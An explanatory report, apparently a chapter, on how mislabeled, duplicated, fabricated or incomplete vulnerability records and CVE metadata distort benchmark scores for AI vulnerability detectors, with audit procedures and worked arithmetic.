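Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, measured how often "vulnerable" labels were right in four datasets of C and C++ functions. Two of them independently read 70 random functions from each dataset, along with the fix and any report of the flaw, then discussed their disagreements. In the sample from Big-Vul, a dataset built from fixes linked to CVEs, 32 of the 70 labels were wrong. About half of these errors came from linked commits, often in Google's Chromium browser project, that did not fix the recorded flaw. The rest came from supporting changes and unrelated edits.

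In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) had three reviewers vote on 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset they checked themselves. For Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, they quoted figures from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. They also introduced their own dataset, PrimeVul.

| Dataset | Source of the "vulnerable" labels | Correct, per Croft and colleagues | Correct, per Ding and colleagues |
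|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Artificial programs with deliberate flaws | 100% | Not checked |
| Devign | Developers' fixes, with the commits screened by hand | 80% | 24% |
| Big-Vul | Fixes linked to CVEs | 54% | 25% (Chen) |
| D2A | Warnings from a static analyser that disappeared after a fix | 29% | Not checked |
| CrossVul | Security fixes | Not checked | 48% (Chen) |
| CVEfixes | Security fixes | Not checked | 52% (Chen) |
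| DiverseVul | Security fixes | Not checked | 60% (Chen) |
| SVEN | Labels checked by hand | Not checked | 94% |
| PrimeVul | Security fixes, with stricter rules | Not checked | 86% or 92%, depending on the rule |

The two figures for Devign are much too far apart to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of about 69–88% and 14–37%. The reviewers asked different questions. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed code was relevant to the flaw behind the label, and they counted doubtful cases as correct. Ding and colleagues asked whether the function itself was vulnerable, and they counted a label as wrong if the flaw was spread across several functions. Ding and colleagues' stricter question is the right one for scoring a model that sees one function at a time.

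PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one that the fix changed, or if the NVD's description names it. A function also counts if the description names its file and the fix changed nothing else in that file. These rules yielded 6,968 vulnerable functions, with far better labels than those in most older datasets. But the rules exclude many vulnerabilities whose fixes span several functions, so the vulnerabilities PrimeVul includes may well be simpler than average.

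Better labels don't help if a function can't be classified on its own. Risse and colleagues found that 88% of 81 papers on machine learning for flaw detection, published from 2020 to 2024, tested models on classifying single functions. In the most popular datasets, more than 90% of functions can't be classified reliably without seeing other code. This is true of functions labeled "safe" as well as those labeled "vulnerable", since many "safe" functions would be vulnerable if a caller passed them bad values. A model that answered "it depends on the caller" would be right but would get no credit.

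Other estimates are lower, partly because the studies define the problem differently. Nong and colleagues cite a large benchmark in which about one CVE in six has a label that nobody could reliably infer from the code supplied. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a language model and a static analyser to trace 1,000 CVEs in C and C++ programs from cause to effect. Of these flaws, 70.3% involved more than one function, and 59.7% involved relevant code outside what the fix had changed. Supplying this extra code raised four models' detection scores on those flaws by 7.5–13%.

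Letting the model browse the whole program seems to solve most of this problem. In a sample of 100 flaws, the agents that Sun and her co-authors tested had opened 87% of the essential lines even when they missed the flaw. Their remaining failures therefore came more from reasoning about the code than from finding it.

When a model writes a report instead of answering "vulnerable" or "safe", the report may describe a different flaw from the one in the label. Sun and her co-authors took 100 reports from each of four models and compared them by hand with the intended flaws. A checker that accepted every report would have been right for 58% of GPT-5.5's reports and 35% of Qwen3.5-27B's. An AI judge that compared each report with the flaw's root cause was right 66–78% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the reports. The judge still got more than one report in five wrong, but its errors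 did not change the order of the four models.

### How wrong labels lower a score

Recall is the share of flawed functions that a detector flags. Suppose a dataset has 100 functions labelled "vulnerable", of which 60 really are flawed. A detector flags 90% of flawed functions and 10% of clean ones.

| | Functions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Really flawed | 60 | 54 |
| Clean, but labelled "vulnerable" | 40 | 4 |
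| Total | 100 | 58 |

The measured recall is 58%, although the true recall is 90%. Even a perfect detector would get only 60%, because it would not flag the 40 clean functions mislabeled as vulnerable.

An auditor who knows how accurate the labels are can undo this. Let a be the share of "vulnerable" labels that are right, and b the share of "safe" functions that are really flawed. Let r be the detector's true recall and f the share of clean functions that it flags. The test measures m, the share of "vulnerable" functions flagged, and n, the share of "safe" functions flagged:

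```
m = a·r + (1 − a)·f
n = b·r + (1 − b)·f
```

Solving the two equations gives the true rates:

```
r = [(1 − b)·m − (1 − a)·n] / (a − b)
f = (a·n − b·m) / (a − b)
```

In the example, a is 0.6. If every "safe" label is right, b is 0, n is 0.10, and r = (0.58 − 0.4 × 0.10) / 0.6 = 0.90. If 2% of the "safe" functions contain undiscovered flaws, n rises to 0.116 because the detector finds most of these flaws and the test counts them as false alarms. With b set to 0.02, the formulas still return 90% and 10%.

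The correction assumes that the detector flags wrongly labelled clean functions as often as other clean functions, and wrongly labelled flawed functions as often as other flawed ones. This is often doubtful, because a clean function that developers changed during a security fix probably sits near risky code and may look suspicious. If the detector flagged half of the 40 clean functions, it would flag 74 of the 100. With n still at 0.10, the formula would then give a recall of 117%. An impossible result is a useful warning, but a smaller violation of the assumption would give a wrong answer that looks plausible.

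The correction also needs a precise value for a. If an auditor reads 100 functions and finds 60 correct labels, the 95% confidence interval for a is about 50–69%. The corrected recall could then be from 79% to 100%. Checking every label in a smaller test is often better than correcting the score of a large one.

### Why some scores are too high

Wrong labels can't be the only problem with these datasets, because they would lead to low scores, and many scores were suspiciously high. Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on Big-Vul, and it reached an F1 score of 68% on that dataset. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged functions that have a "vulnerable" label. If only 25% of Big-Vul's "vulnerable" labels are right, a perfect detector would have a recall of 25% and an F1 score of at most 40%. StarCoder2 could beat that only by learning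 which functions the dataset labels as vulnerable, whether or not they contain a flaw.

If 54% of the labels are correct, which is the more generous count, a perfect detector could reach an F1 of 70% on Big-Vul, and StarCoder2 would look almost perfect. But the same trained model scored 3% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul instead raised this to only 18%. Better labels don't explain the whole drop, because PrimeVul also has a smaller share of vulnerable functions than Big-Vul, which lowers F1 for any imperfect detector.

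Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, did not reveal the problem. StarCoder2 scored 97.0% on PrimeVul, while a detector that called every function safe would have scored 97.3%.

Scores are high partly because some test functions also appear in the training data. Ding and her co-authors found exact copies of 12.7% of Big-Vul's vulnerable test functions and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes. Croft and colleagues measured the effect by training a detector and removing near-copies from the test set. On D2A, where each distinct function had 57 duplicates on average, recall fell from 63% to 5%. On Big-Vul the overall result hardly changed, so a builder has to measure the effect of duplicates rather than assume it.

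Models can also pick up superficial cues. Risse and his co-authors trained a simple classifier on how often each word occurred in a function, ignoring word order. It did about as well as the leading detectors of the time. Word counts don't show whether a length check comes before or after a copy, but they may be enough to identify which project a function comes from. In Big-Vul, 36% of the "vulnerable" functions are from Chromium, so a detector that recognised Chromium's vocabulary might score somewhat higher without understanding any flaw.

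A good defence is to test the model on each vulnerable function together with its fixed version and give credit only if it gets both right. The two versions usually share most of their code. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 got both right in 2.3% of pairs and called both versions safe in 88.3%. The check is just as useful for today's much stronger models.

Another defence is an independent test set. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) combined seven datasets with 304,726 pairs of old and new functions, and kept 100,745 after removing duplicates and contradictions. This reduction is less serious than it looks, because most of the discarded pairs were Big-Vul entries whose two versions were identical, and these were probably functions that the fix had not touched.

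Li and his co-authors also built BenchVul, a test with 50 vulnerable functions and their fixes for each of MITRE's top 25 flaw types. Seven researchers checked the samples and found that 92% were genuine, understandable on their own and of the right type. After training on the Big-Vul dataset, UniXcoder, a small code model, scored 0.776 on held-out functions from that dataset but 0.519 on BenchVul, which is close to guessing.

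Training on a cleaned dataset raised the model's BenchVul score to 0.767, and adding artificial flaws raised it to 0.874. The second gain may come partly from the model learning patterns specific to the system that generated those flaws, because BenchVul also includes artificial flaws made with that system for the rarer types.

### Mismatched materials in CyberGym

Executable tests avoid many of these problems because a crash shows that a flaw exists, but that flaw may not be the one named in the task. *CyberGym*'s checker compares the old version of a program with the fixed one, but the two often differ by many changes, any of which might have stopped the crash.

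Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks. For each task, they treated the flaw behind the stored crash report as the intended one and checked whether the description, the patch and the two versions of the program matched it. A language model reviewed each task in two separate rounds. Its verdicts agreed on 1,400 tasks, and human experts decided the other 107. In a blind review of 90 of the agreed tasks, people overturned two labels, both false reports of a problem.

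The audit found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%):

| Problem | Tasks | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed version still contains part of the flaw | 178 | A correct input may crash both versions and fail |
| The description also fits another flaw that remains in the fixed version | 27 | An input that fits the description may crash both versions and fail |
| The description and the patch both point to a different flaw | 110 | The model may look for the wrong flaw |
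| Only the description is misleading | 14 | The model may look in the wrong place |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | None in CyberGym's main setting, where the model doesn't see the patch |

One incomplete fix is in htslib, a library for genetic data. The developers added a check that rejects positions below 0, but the program subtracts 1 before it uses the position. A position of 0 therefore passes the check and still makes the program read outside the array, so the check should have rejected everything below 1.

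According to Ding and Wu, CyberGym's builders had reported 18 incomplete patches and updated the fixed versions after reviewing them by hand. The audit classified 217 fixed versions as still containing part or all of the intended flaw, including cases where the description and patch were also wrong. Most of these judgements come from reading code rather than running it. They also depend on whether the same mistake in two similar functions counts as one flaw or two, which is the abstraction problem that Christey and Martin described.

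Ding and Wu then ran the model GLM-5.3 once on every task, with a four-hour limit per task. It passed 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%. To see which flaw each passing input had triggered, they compared the crash with the stored report. They accepted the input if the type of error and the top three functions in the crash matched. Otherwise, they used a language model to examine the cause. They classified 89 inputs as having triggered a different flaw, and had too little evidence to classify another 10.

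In one such task, the intended flaw was in how HarfBuzz, a text layout library, reads tables of substitute characters. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table and instead crashed different font-reading code in the library. It passed because the fixed version happened to include an unrelated repair to that code.

Some inputs passed by triggering a different flaw from the one in the crash report, and faulty materials explain only some of these passes. This happened with 28 of 70 passing inputs (40%) in tasks where the description and patch pointed to the wrong flaw, but also with 39 of 1,052 (3.7%) in tasks where the audit had found no problem.

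| Tasks counted | Every pass | Only passes judged to trigger the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| The 1,169 with no inconsistency found | 90.0% | 86.3% |

The stricter rule lowers the score and removing doubtful tasks raises it, so doing both leaves GLM-5.3's score almost unchanged. The 78.8% score is probably too harsh, because it penalises a model for following a wrong description. The 86.3% score is fairer, although the remaining tasks may be easier than the removed ones for unrelated reasons.

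The checker also made the opposite mistake in 20 tasks, rejecting GLM-5.3's input because it crashed the fixed version too, even though the input had apparently triggered the intended flaw.

These figures cover one run of one model, and nobody has independently checked the verdicts on which flaw each input triggered. Even so, the audit suggests that a gap of a few points between two models on CyberGym may be weak evidence of which is better at reproducing a particular flaw.

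Benchmarks with other kinds of checker need similar attention. Ding and Wu cite a 2025 checklist that covers ten agent benchmarks, including CVE-Bench, and treats faulty tasks and faulty verdicts as separate problems. A web-attack checker that accepted a slow reply as proof of SQL injection, for example, would give a faulty verdict when a model had only overloaded the server.

CVE-Bench has also had more than one version, and *CyberEvolver* ran its agents on version 2.1. A later version may have different tasks or stricter checks, so a chart should not mix scores from different versions unless someone has rerun the models.

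### Records of flaws that never existed

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published dozens of security advisories, many of them about the database program SQLite. Several already had CVEs with high severity scores. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), a 30 July post for the security company JFrog, reports that 54 of 55 advisories from the account were fabricated. The other described a real bug but included unverified details.

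Berger documents six of the SQLite cases. He downloaded the versions named in the advisories, compiled them with AddressSanitizer and ran each supposed proof of concept. None caused a crash, and some were not even valid database commands. The source code gave further evidence:

- CVE-2026-51302, which had a severity score of 9.8, blamed a function that developers added only in 2025, long after the version named in the advisory.
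- CVE-2026-51296 cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines.
- CVE-2026-51303 credited a fix to version 3.51.3, but the file in question had not changed since the previous version.

This is strong evidence for those six. For the other 48, the post gives only the overall verdict. JFrog also ran the advisories through an AI-text detector, but the result is weak evidence because a person can use AI to describe a real flaw.

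SQLite's lead developer had reached a similar view the day before. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) wrote that a random sample had turned up no valid flaws, and later that MITRE had never contacted the project. Coopersmith (2026) reports in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE apparently rejected the whole batch on 31 July. He explains that MITRE, like most other CNAs that cover software they don't produce, relies on finders to check their own reports because it often lacks the money, software or details to do so itself.

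Fifty-four fabricated advisories are very few compared with the nearly 90,000 CVE records published in the first ten months of 2026. But these were discovered quickly because SQLite is famous and its developers were watching, and invented flaws in an obscure plugin could go unnoticed for years.

An executable test would have excluded all six documented cases, because their proofs of concept don't work. A test that asks models to classify or explain CVE descriptions could have included them. A severity cut-off would not have helped, because three of the six scored above 9.0. Anyone who built a test from records downloaded that week should check whether MITRE has since rejected any of them.

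### Wrong flaw types and versions

A record can describe a real flaw but give the wrong weakness type (CWE). Li and co-authors compared the types in three datasets with those in the NVD in December 2024. The types matched for 75% of the samples in PrimeVul, 71% in Big-Vul and 43% in DiverseVul. Most of the mismatches arose because the datasets' types were out of date or missing, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the NVD itself is wrong.

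Wrong type labels make a model's success rates on different types of flaws look more alike than they are. The hypothetical model solves 80% of memory errors and 30% of access-control errors. If a quarter of the tasks in each group belong in the other, the measured rates are 67.5% and 42.5%. The overall score doesn't change, but the gap between the two types shrinks from 50 points to 25. Using these rates to predict the model's success on a different mix of flaws would give the wrong answer.

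Errors in affected versions do change the overall score, as in the earlier example of Songjar 2.2. In the CyberGym audit, Ding and Wu found no task in which the "vulnerable" version already had the fix, but 14% of the "fixed" versions apparently still contained at least part of the flaw. The lack of errors among the vulnerable versions is unsurprising, because CyberGym's builders had seen each of them crash. Labels that rest only on the version range in a CVE record have not been checked this way.

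If a proof of concept exists, a builder can run it on every release. Songjar's 201-byte file would crash versions 2.0 to 2.3, showing that a record listing only 2.3 is incomplete. A release that doesn't crash still needs checking, because an older version may contain the same overflow but expect a slightly different file format, so the input never reaches the overflow.

### An audit procedure

An audit of a test should begin with a written definition of a correct task. The two results for Devign show how much this definition matters. Reviewers of labelled code could choose from "flawed", "flawed only if other code allows it", "clean" and "impossible to tell". For executable tasks, the definition must also specify whether any flaw that fits the description counts, or only the one in the crash report.

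The easiest checks come first, and a script can run most of them on the whole test. It can find duplicates, rejected CVEs, and functions or line numbers that don't exist in the stated version. It can also list records that have no link to a fix and no mention on the project's own security page. Either gap is a reason for a person to check the record, though not proof that it is false.

People then review a random sample. The table shows how precise the estimated error rate is for different sample sizes, at 95% confidence.

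| Tasks reviewed | Largest margin of error | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.75% |

Reviewing about 100 tasks is enough to tell a good benchmark from a bad one, though 400 are better for correcting a score. A benchmark with only 40 tasks, such as CVE-Bench, needs a full review. Auditors can sample suspicious groups more heavily, as long as the final estimate weights each group by its true size. In the CyberGym audit's blind review, two of 90 labels (2.2%) were wrong. Both came from a group the auditors had over-sampled, so the weighted estimate was lower, at 0.85%.

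Two people should review each task independently, without seeing the stored label if possible, and a third should settle disagreements. The audit should report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much the first two agreed beyond chance. Suppose each reviewer calls 60% of labels correct and they agree on 82% of tasks. Chance alone would produce 52% agreement, so they achieved 30 of the possible 48 percentage points above chance, a kappa of about 0.63. Croft and colleagues had a kappa of 0.627, so even people with several years' experience in software security often disagreed at first. Running the same language model twice does not replace a second reviewer, because it may make the same mistake both times.

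For executable tasks, the auditor should rebuild the old and fixed versions and rerun the stored proof of concept several times on each. The old version should crash every time, and the fixed version should never crash. The auditor should also run the inputs that models submitted and compare each crash with the intended one. A different error message or location doesn't prove that the flaw is different, so a person needs to examine those cases. A person should also examine inputs that crash both versions, since the checker may have rejected some correct answers because the fix was incomplete.

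Finally, the builder should publish the score with and without the doubtful tasks, using a rule for "doubtful" that was fixed before anyone saw the results. Reporting the lowest and highest possible scores also helps. GLM-5.3 passed 1,052 of the 1,169 CyberGym tasks that had no inconsistency. Its score would be 69.8% if all 338 doubtful tasks were counted as fails, and 92.2% if they were all counted as passes. Listing the removed tasks by flaw type and project lets readers see whether removing them changed the mix of tasks.

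## Handling missing, late and conflicting fields

A record can describe a real flaw correctly and still have blank fields. A test builder needs a severity score to select only critical flaws, a CWE code to group results by flaw type and, to report results by product, product names that a script can match. Records without the needed fields often drop out of the test. If two organisations filled in the same field differently, the flaw's place in the test depends on whose entry the builder's script reads.

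### How the gaps grew

Before 2024, NVD analysts generally kept up with new CVEs. In February 2024 the contract for this work lapsed, and analysis almost stopped. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), CISA had also withdrawn funding that covered about half of the database's budget in 2023. NIST hired analysts under a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. To do that, it needed to process about 6,200 records a month, but it has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025.

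On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped aiming to analyse every CVE. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. They now prioritise flaws in the KEV catalogue, software that the federal government uses, and critical software. NIST moved unprocessed records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", though anyone can email to ask for a particular record to be processed. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 CVEs had been published in 2026 by 18 November. At the 2025 pace, analysts would process at most 42% of them in a full year.

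The number of records without NVD details is easy to overstate. jericho.blog's *NVD gives up* (2026) reports the database's own counts from just before and after the change, when the "Not Scheduled" status began with 123,755 records, over a third of the total. By 7 May the count was 46,788, and jericho.blog's *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (2026) asks where the other 76,967 went. NIST's April notice that staff would move records deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches probably explains most of the drop. The deferred records already had NVD details, although some of those details may be out of date.

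Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted what happened to CVEs published from 15 April to 15 June 2026:

| | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published and not rejected | 13,441 | 100% |
| Selected for NVD analysis | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed so far | 6,759 | 50% |
| Given an NVD product statement | 6,755 | 50% |
| Given an NVD severity score | 2,645 | 20% |

Bos's post promotes a service that fills these gaps, but its counts come from public data. NVD staff may since have analysed some of the records that were waiting.

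Poleg's longer series, *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*, shows the share with an NVD severity score falling from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth in July 2026. Poleg attributes the fall to NVD scoring the same number of records while the total tripled. But that alone would have left about 30% scored, so NVD staff must also be scoring fewer records. This fits the new policy of normally adding a score only if nobody else has.

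A blank NVD score is weak evidence that a flaw is minor. The security company Sonatype examined 1,552 open-source flaws disclosed in 2025 and found that 64% had no NVD score, according to IT Pro's *Security experts claim the CVE program isn’t up to scratch anymore*. Sonatype scored the missing ones itself and rated almost half of them high or critical, Help Net Security's *What happens when vulnerability scores fall apart?* reports. The NVD scores that did arrive took six weeks on average, so a test built from very recent flaws would have been missing even more scores.

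The rules may change again. On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernising the database, including how to use AI and automation, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In one response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to the whole CVE system. NIST does not appear to have announced a decision yet. CISA has meanwhile introduced a new framework for the CVE programme (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CVE program shake-up*). Builders should keep a dated copy of the records they used, because the same search may return different flaws a few months later.

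### What a filter on NVD fields selects

Requiring complete records makes a test biased as well as smaller, because the April policy makes the gaps far from random. NIST counts software as critical if, for example, it runs with elevated privileges, has direct access to a network, or controls access to data. Operating systems and firewalls clearly meet this definition. Songjar doesn't, so unless a federal agency uses it, its record will contain only what its CNA and CISA supplied.

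A test that required NVD details would now over-represent operating systems, network equipment and software common in US government offices. It would probably contain too few WordPress plugins and hobby projects, and therefore too few flaws involving cross-site scripting or missing permission checks. NIST has not published an exact list of the products it covers, so nobody outside NIST can calculate the size of the shift.

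Exploited flaws would be over-represented too, but still rare. If attackers exploit about 1% of CVEs, and NVD staff analyse all of those but only half of the rest, exploited flaws make up about 2% of the analysed records.

Filtering on the NVD's own severity score now gives an unrepresentative sample. Most records that qualify come from CNAs that left the score blank, and the rest include cases where NVD staff thought the existing score was unsupported. In 2023 the same filter would have included nearly every CVE, so a model's results on a 2023 sample and a current one would come from quite different populations.

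Status labels and publication dates can also cause errors. NIST's list of status labels (2022, last updated in April 2026) shows that records marked "Not Scheduled" on the website appear as "Deferred" in the data feed for programs. A script that searched the feed for "Not Scheduled" would find nothing and might treat every record as complete. According to Gooding (2026), MITRE has acknowledged inaccurate publication times in 87% of its own recent CVE records. An error of a few hours hardly matters, but a builder who uses dates to avoid contamination should check when the fix or first advisory became public.

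### How often severity scores disagree

To produce a CVSS 3.1 base score, a person answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to do something, and how much secret data the attack exposes. A formula turns the answers into the score.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the scores of 43,997 CVEs that both a CNA and the NVD had rated, and found that the two scores differed for 26,931 of them (61%). The direction of the difference depended partly on the kind of CNA. Where the scores differed, the CNA's score minus the NVD's was about 1.2 points higher for suppliers than for other CNAs, and about 1.1 points lower for security researchers.

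People also disagree when they do the same job with the same instructions. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had pairs of its cybersecurity specialists score 69 flaws, and the two gave identical answers to all eight questions for eight flaws (12%). That figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because two people who agree on each question 77% of the time, independently of the other questions, will agree on all eight only about 12% of the time. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and that a second person checks every score.

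NIST publishes similar question-by-question comparisons for individual CNAs. Answers from HackerOne, a bug bounty company, matched NIST's 79.5% of the time across 22 flaws (NIST, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026*, 2026). Answers from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, matched 93.8% of the time, but across only six flaws (NIST, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ENISA as of 04/08/2026*, 2026).

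Even the same person often rates the same vulnerability differently the second time. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same problems again, and 68% put at least one in a different severity class. Two of the four problems in the follow-up were missing safeguards that some participants did not consider vulnerabilities at all. For the other two, a cross-site scripting flaw and a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, 25 of 59 ratings (42%) changed class. Ratings rose about as often as they fell, so the raters had not simply become stricter.

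A company that distributes Linux with extra protection switched on may reasonably give a flaw a lower score than the original developers did. Other disagreements come from thin descriptions. For a 2019 flaw in runC, which runs isolated programs called containers, SUSE and Red Hat used one description and rated the attack as complex, while the NVD and Canonical used another and rated it as simple. Two analysts who had carried out the attack told Zhang and colleagues that it required administrator rights inside the container, a requirement that all four organisations had understated.

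NVD analysts also said they may have to assume the worst case when key information is missing. In the HackerOne comparison, the company rated one flaw's effect on confidentiality low, but NIST rated it high because the record listed no limiting factors. A filter for high NVD scores may therefore favour vaguely described flaws, which are also hard to turn into tasks.

Zhang and colleagues report less disagreement since 2025, but the drop is partly due to how they counted. If only the CNA had scored a flaw, they treated the NVD as agreeing. As NVD staff stopped adding second scores, measured disagreement would have fallen even if the CNAs had scored as before.

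### What "CVSS 9 and above" does to a test

One scoring decision can determine whether a flaw passes a severity filter. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that gives an attacker full control remotely, with no account and no action by the victim, scores 9.8. If the scorer decides that the victim must first open a page, the score is 8.8, and a filter set at 9.0 excludes the flaw. Raters often disagree on this question. In the survey, 58% said stored cross-site scripting, where the attacker's script waits on a website for visitors, requires action by the victim, and most of the others said it does not.

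Suppose a careful panel would call 100 of 1,000 flaws critical. Two organisations score all 1,000 independently. Each gives a score of 9 or more to 70% of the critical flaws and 5% of the rest. A model solves 60% of the critical flaws and 40% of the others.

| The builder includes a flaw if | Tasks | Share that the panel would call critical | Model's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen organisation scores it 9 or more | 115 | 61% | 52% |
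| Both organisations do | 51 | 96% | 59% |
| Either organisation does | 179 | 51% | 50% |

The model's true rate on critical flaws is 60%. Requiring high scores from two organisations gives an estimate close to that, but leaves fewer than half as many tasks as using one organisation's score. The gain in accuracy would be smaller in practice, because two scorers who read the same poor description tend to make the same mistake. Most new CVEs also no longer have an NVD score to compare with the CNA's.

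Many researchers have relied on such scores. Zhang and colleagues read 100 papers from leading conferences that mentioned CVSS and judged that scoring disagreements could substantially affect the results of 25 of them. Ten of those 25 used scores as an input or to choose which flaws to study.

A builder who wants a severity cut-off should name the source of the scores and report how many tasks would be added or removed if the cut-off moved by one point. It is often better to drop the cut-off and report results by severity band, so that readers can see whether the model's success depends on severity.

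### Filling the gaps

| Source | Severity | Flaw type | Affected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CNA's own section | From nearly 80% of CVE programme participants | A CWE code is only recommended | Always, but not always in a form that scripts can match |
| NVD | About 20% of new CVEs | Records that staff analyse | About 50% of new CVEs |
| CISA's Vulnrichment | Records whose CNA gave no score | Yes | Not since December 2024 |

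The CNA's fields are the natural starting point, because a supplier often knows things about its product that it hasn't published. NIST has warned that submitters' scores may be biased, though it gave the Inspector General's office no evidence of this. Quality varies between CNAs. Among the 20 with the most data, Oracle agreed with the NVD most closely, while VulDB typically differed from it on three of the eight answers. A builder who takes all scores from CNAs should therefore check whether one CNA supplies most of the "critical" tasks.

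Vulnrichment, which CISA launched in May 2024, can fill many gaps in severity and flaw type, but CISA stopped writing product statements partly because they took so long. For open-source code, a builder can use package names instead. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) lists two standards for this, the Open Source Vulnerability format and the Package URL, but neither helps with a product such as a commercial firewall.

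Labelling by hand works well for a small test. Participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey typically took five minutes to score a flaw, so two people could each score 500 flaws in about 83 hours combined. Years of CVSS experience made no measurable difference to how closely participants followed the official guidance, but knowing the guidance did. Raters should therefore agree on written rules for the awkward questions before they start. Once a task exists, a flaw's type is usually easier to settle than its severity, because the rater can look at the patch and the crash.

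A model can fill in thousands of records quickly, but it may reproduce one organisation's habits. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a language model that predicts the eight answers from a flaw's description, and tested it separately on each CNA's scores. On the flaws Wordfence scored, its accuracy at predicting whether a victim has to act was about 40% below the published figure. The Inspector General's office also tried an AI model and found about as much inconsistency as there was between its specialists. Newer models may well do better, but no model can recover facts that the description leaves out.

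Builders who use a model this way should check a random sample of its answers by hand, including records where the field was originally blank, because those are the harder cases. They should avoid using the model under test, since it may mislabel the kinds of flaw it fails to solve.

### Putting bounds on what is still missing

Suppose a builder wants to know how common memory errors are among 100 records. Sixty records list a flaw type, and 30 of those are memory errors. The true share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 40 blank records is a memory error, to 70%, if all of them are. Ignoring the blank records gives 30 out of 60, or 50%, which is right only if memory errors are equally common among the blank records.

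This range carries straight into a score. The hypothetical model from earlier solves 80% of memory errors and 30% of other flaws. If s is the share of memory errors, its expected success rate is:

```
0.80 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s) = 0.30 + 0.50 × s
```

With s between 30% and 70%, the success rate lies between 45% and 65%. The 20-point width of this range is the share of blank records (40%) multiplied by the gap between the model's two success rates (50 points). For a second model that solves 60% of memory errors and 50% of other flaws, the range is only 53% to 57%. The first model does better only if memory errors make up more than half of the flaws, so we can't yet tell from the records which model should rank first.

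Checking some of the blank records narrows the range quickly. Suppose the builder picks 20 of the 40 at random and finds four memory errors. Between 34 and 54 of the 100 records must then be memory errors, which puts the first model's success rate between 47% and 57%. Because the sample is random, the builder can also use it to estimate how many of the remaining 20 are memory errors. At 95% confidence, the total is between 34 and 44, which puts the first model's success rate between 47% and 52%. The second model's is then higher, between 53% and 54%.

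The same arithmetic shows how much uncertainty comes from relying on the NVD alone. NVD staff had analysed only half of the CVEs in Bos's two-month count. For a model with a 50-point gap between flaw types, the unknown types in the other half would leave a range of about 25 points.

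## Reading counts of flaws found by AI

The number of CVEs credited to an AI system and the rise in the CVE total since a model's release both depend on much more than the model. People cite these numbers because counting new flaws found in real software seems to avoid the problems of old records, since nobody has to choose tasks or label answers. They also cite them because AI systems are nearing the maximum scores on existing benchmarks. The security company Armadin said its agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

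### From money spent to CVEs published

A system's CVE count is the product of six quantities:

```
published CVEs = money spent on the search
               × candidate findings per dollar
               × share of candidates that reviewers confirm
               × share of confirmed flaws that the finder reports
               × share of reported flaws that get a CVE
               × share of those CVEs published so far
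```

The second and third best reflect the system's ability, but they also depend on the code and the people involved. A neglected program yields more flaws per dollar than a well-audited one. Staff also affect the results. In Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), Palo Alto's Klarich credits much of the result to a harness, software that feeds the models context and connects them to the code.

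The last three quantities mostly reflect how much time people have to write reports, and what maintainers and CNAs decide. In this invented example, they reverse the comparison between two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Code searched | 100 million lines | 10 million lines |
| Money spent, including staff | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Candidate findings | 1,500 | 200 |
| Confirmed flaws | 600 | 120 |
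| Reported | 500 | 60 |
| Given a CVE | 400 | 40 |
| CVEs published so far | 300 | 20 |
| Confirmed flaws per million lines | 6 | 12 |
| Confirmed flaws per $10,000 | 3 | 6 |

System A has 15 times as many published CVEs as System B, but B finds twice as many confirmed flaws per line of code and per dollar. A still leads when CVE counts are divided by budget, with 1.5 published CVEs per $10,000 compared with B's 1, so comparing the systems fairly requires counts of confirmed flaws.

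Even then, B may not be the better system. It may have searched buggier code, and its yield would probably fall if it spent another $1.8 million on the same 10 million lines, because it would run out of easy flaws. A fair comparison would give both systems the same code and budget.

### The rise in 2026

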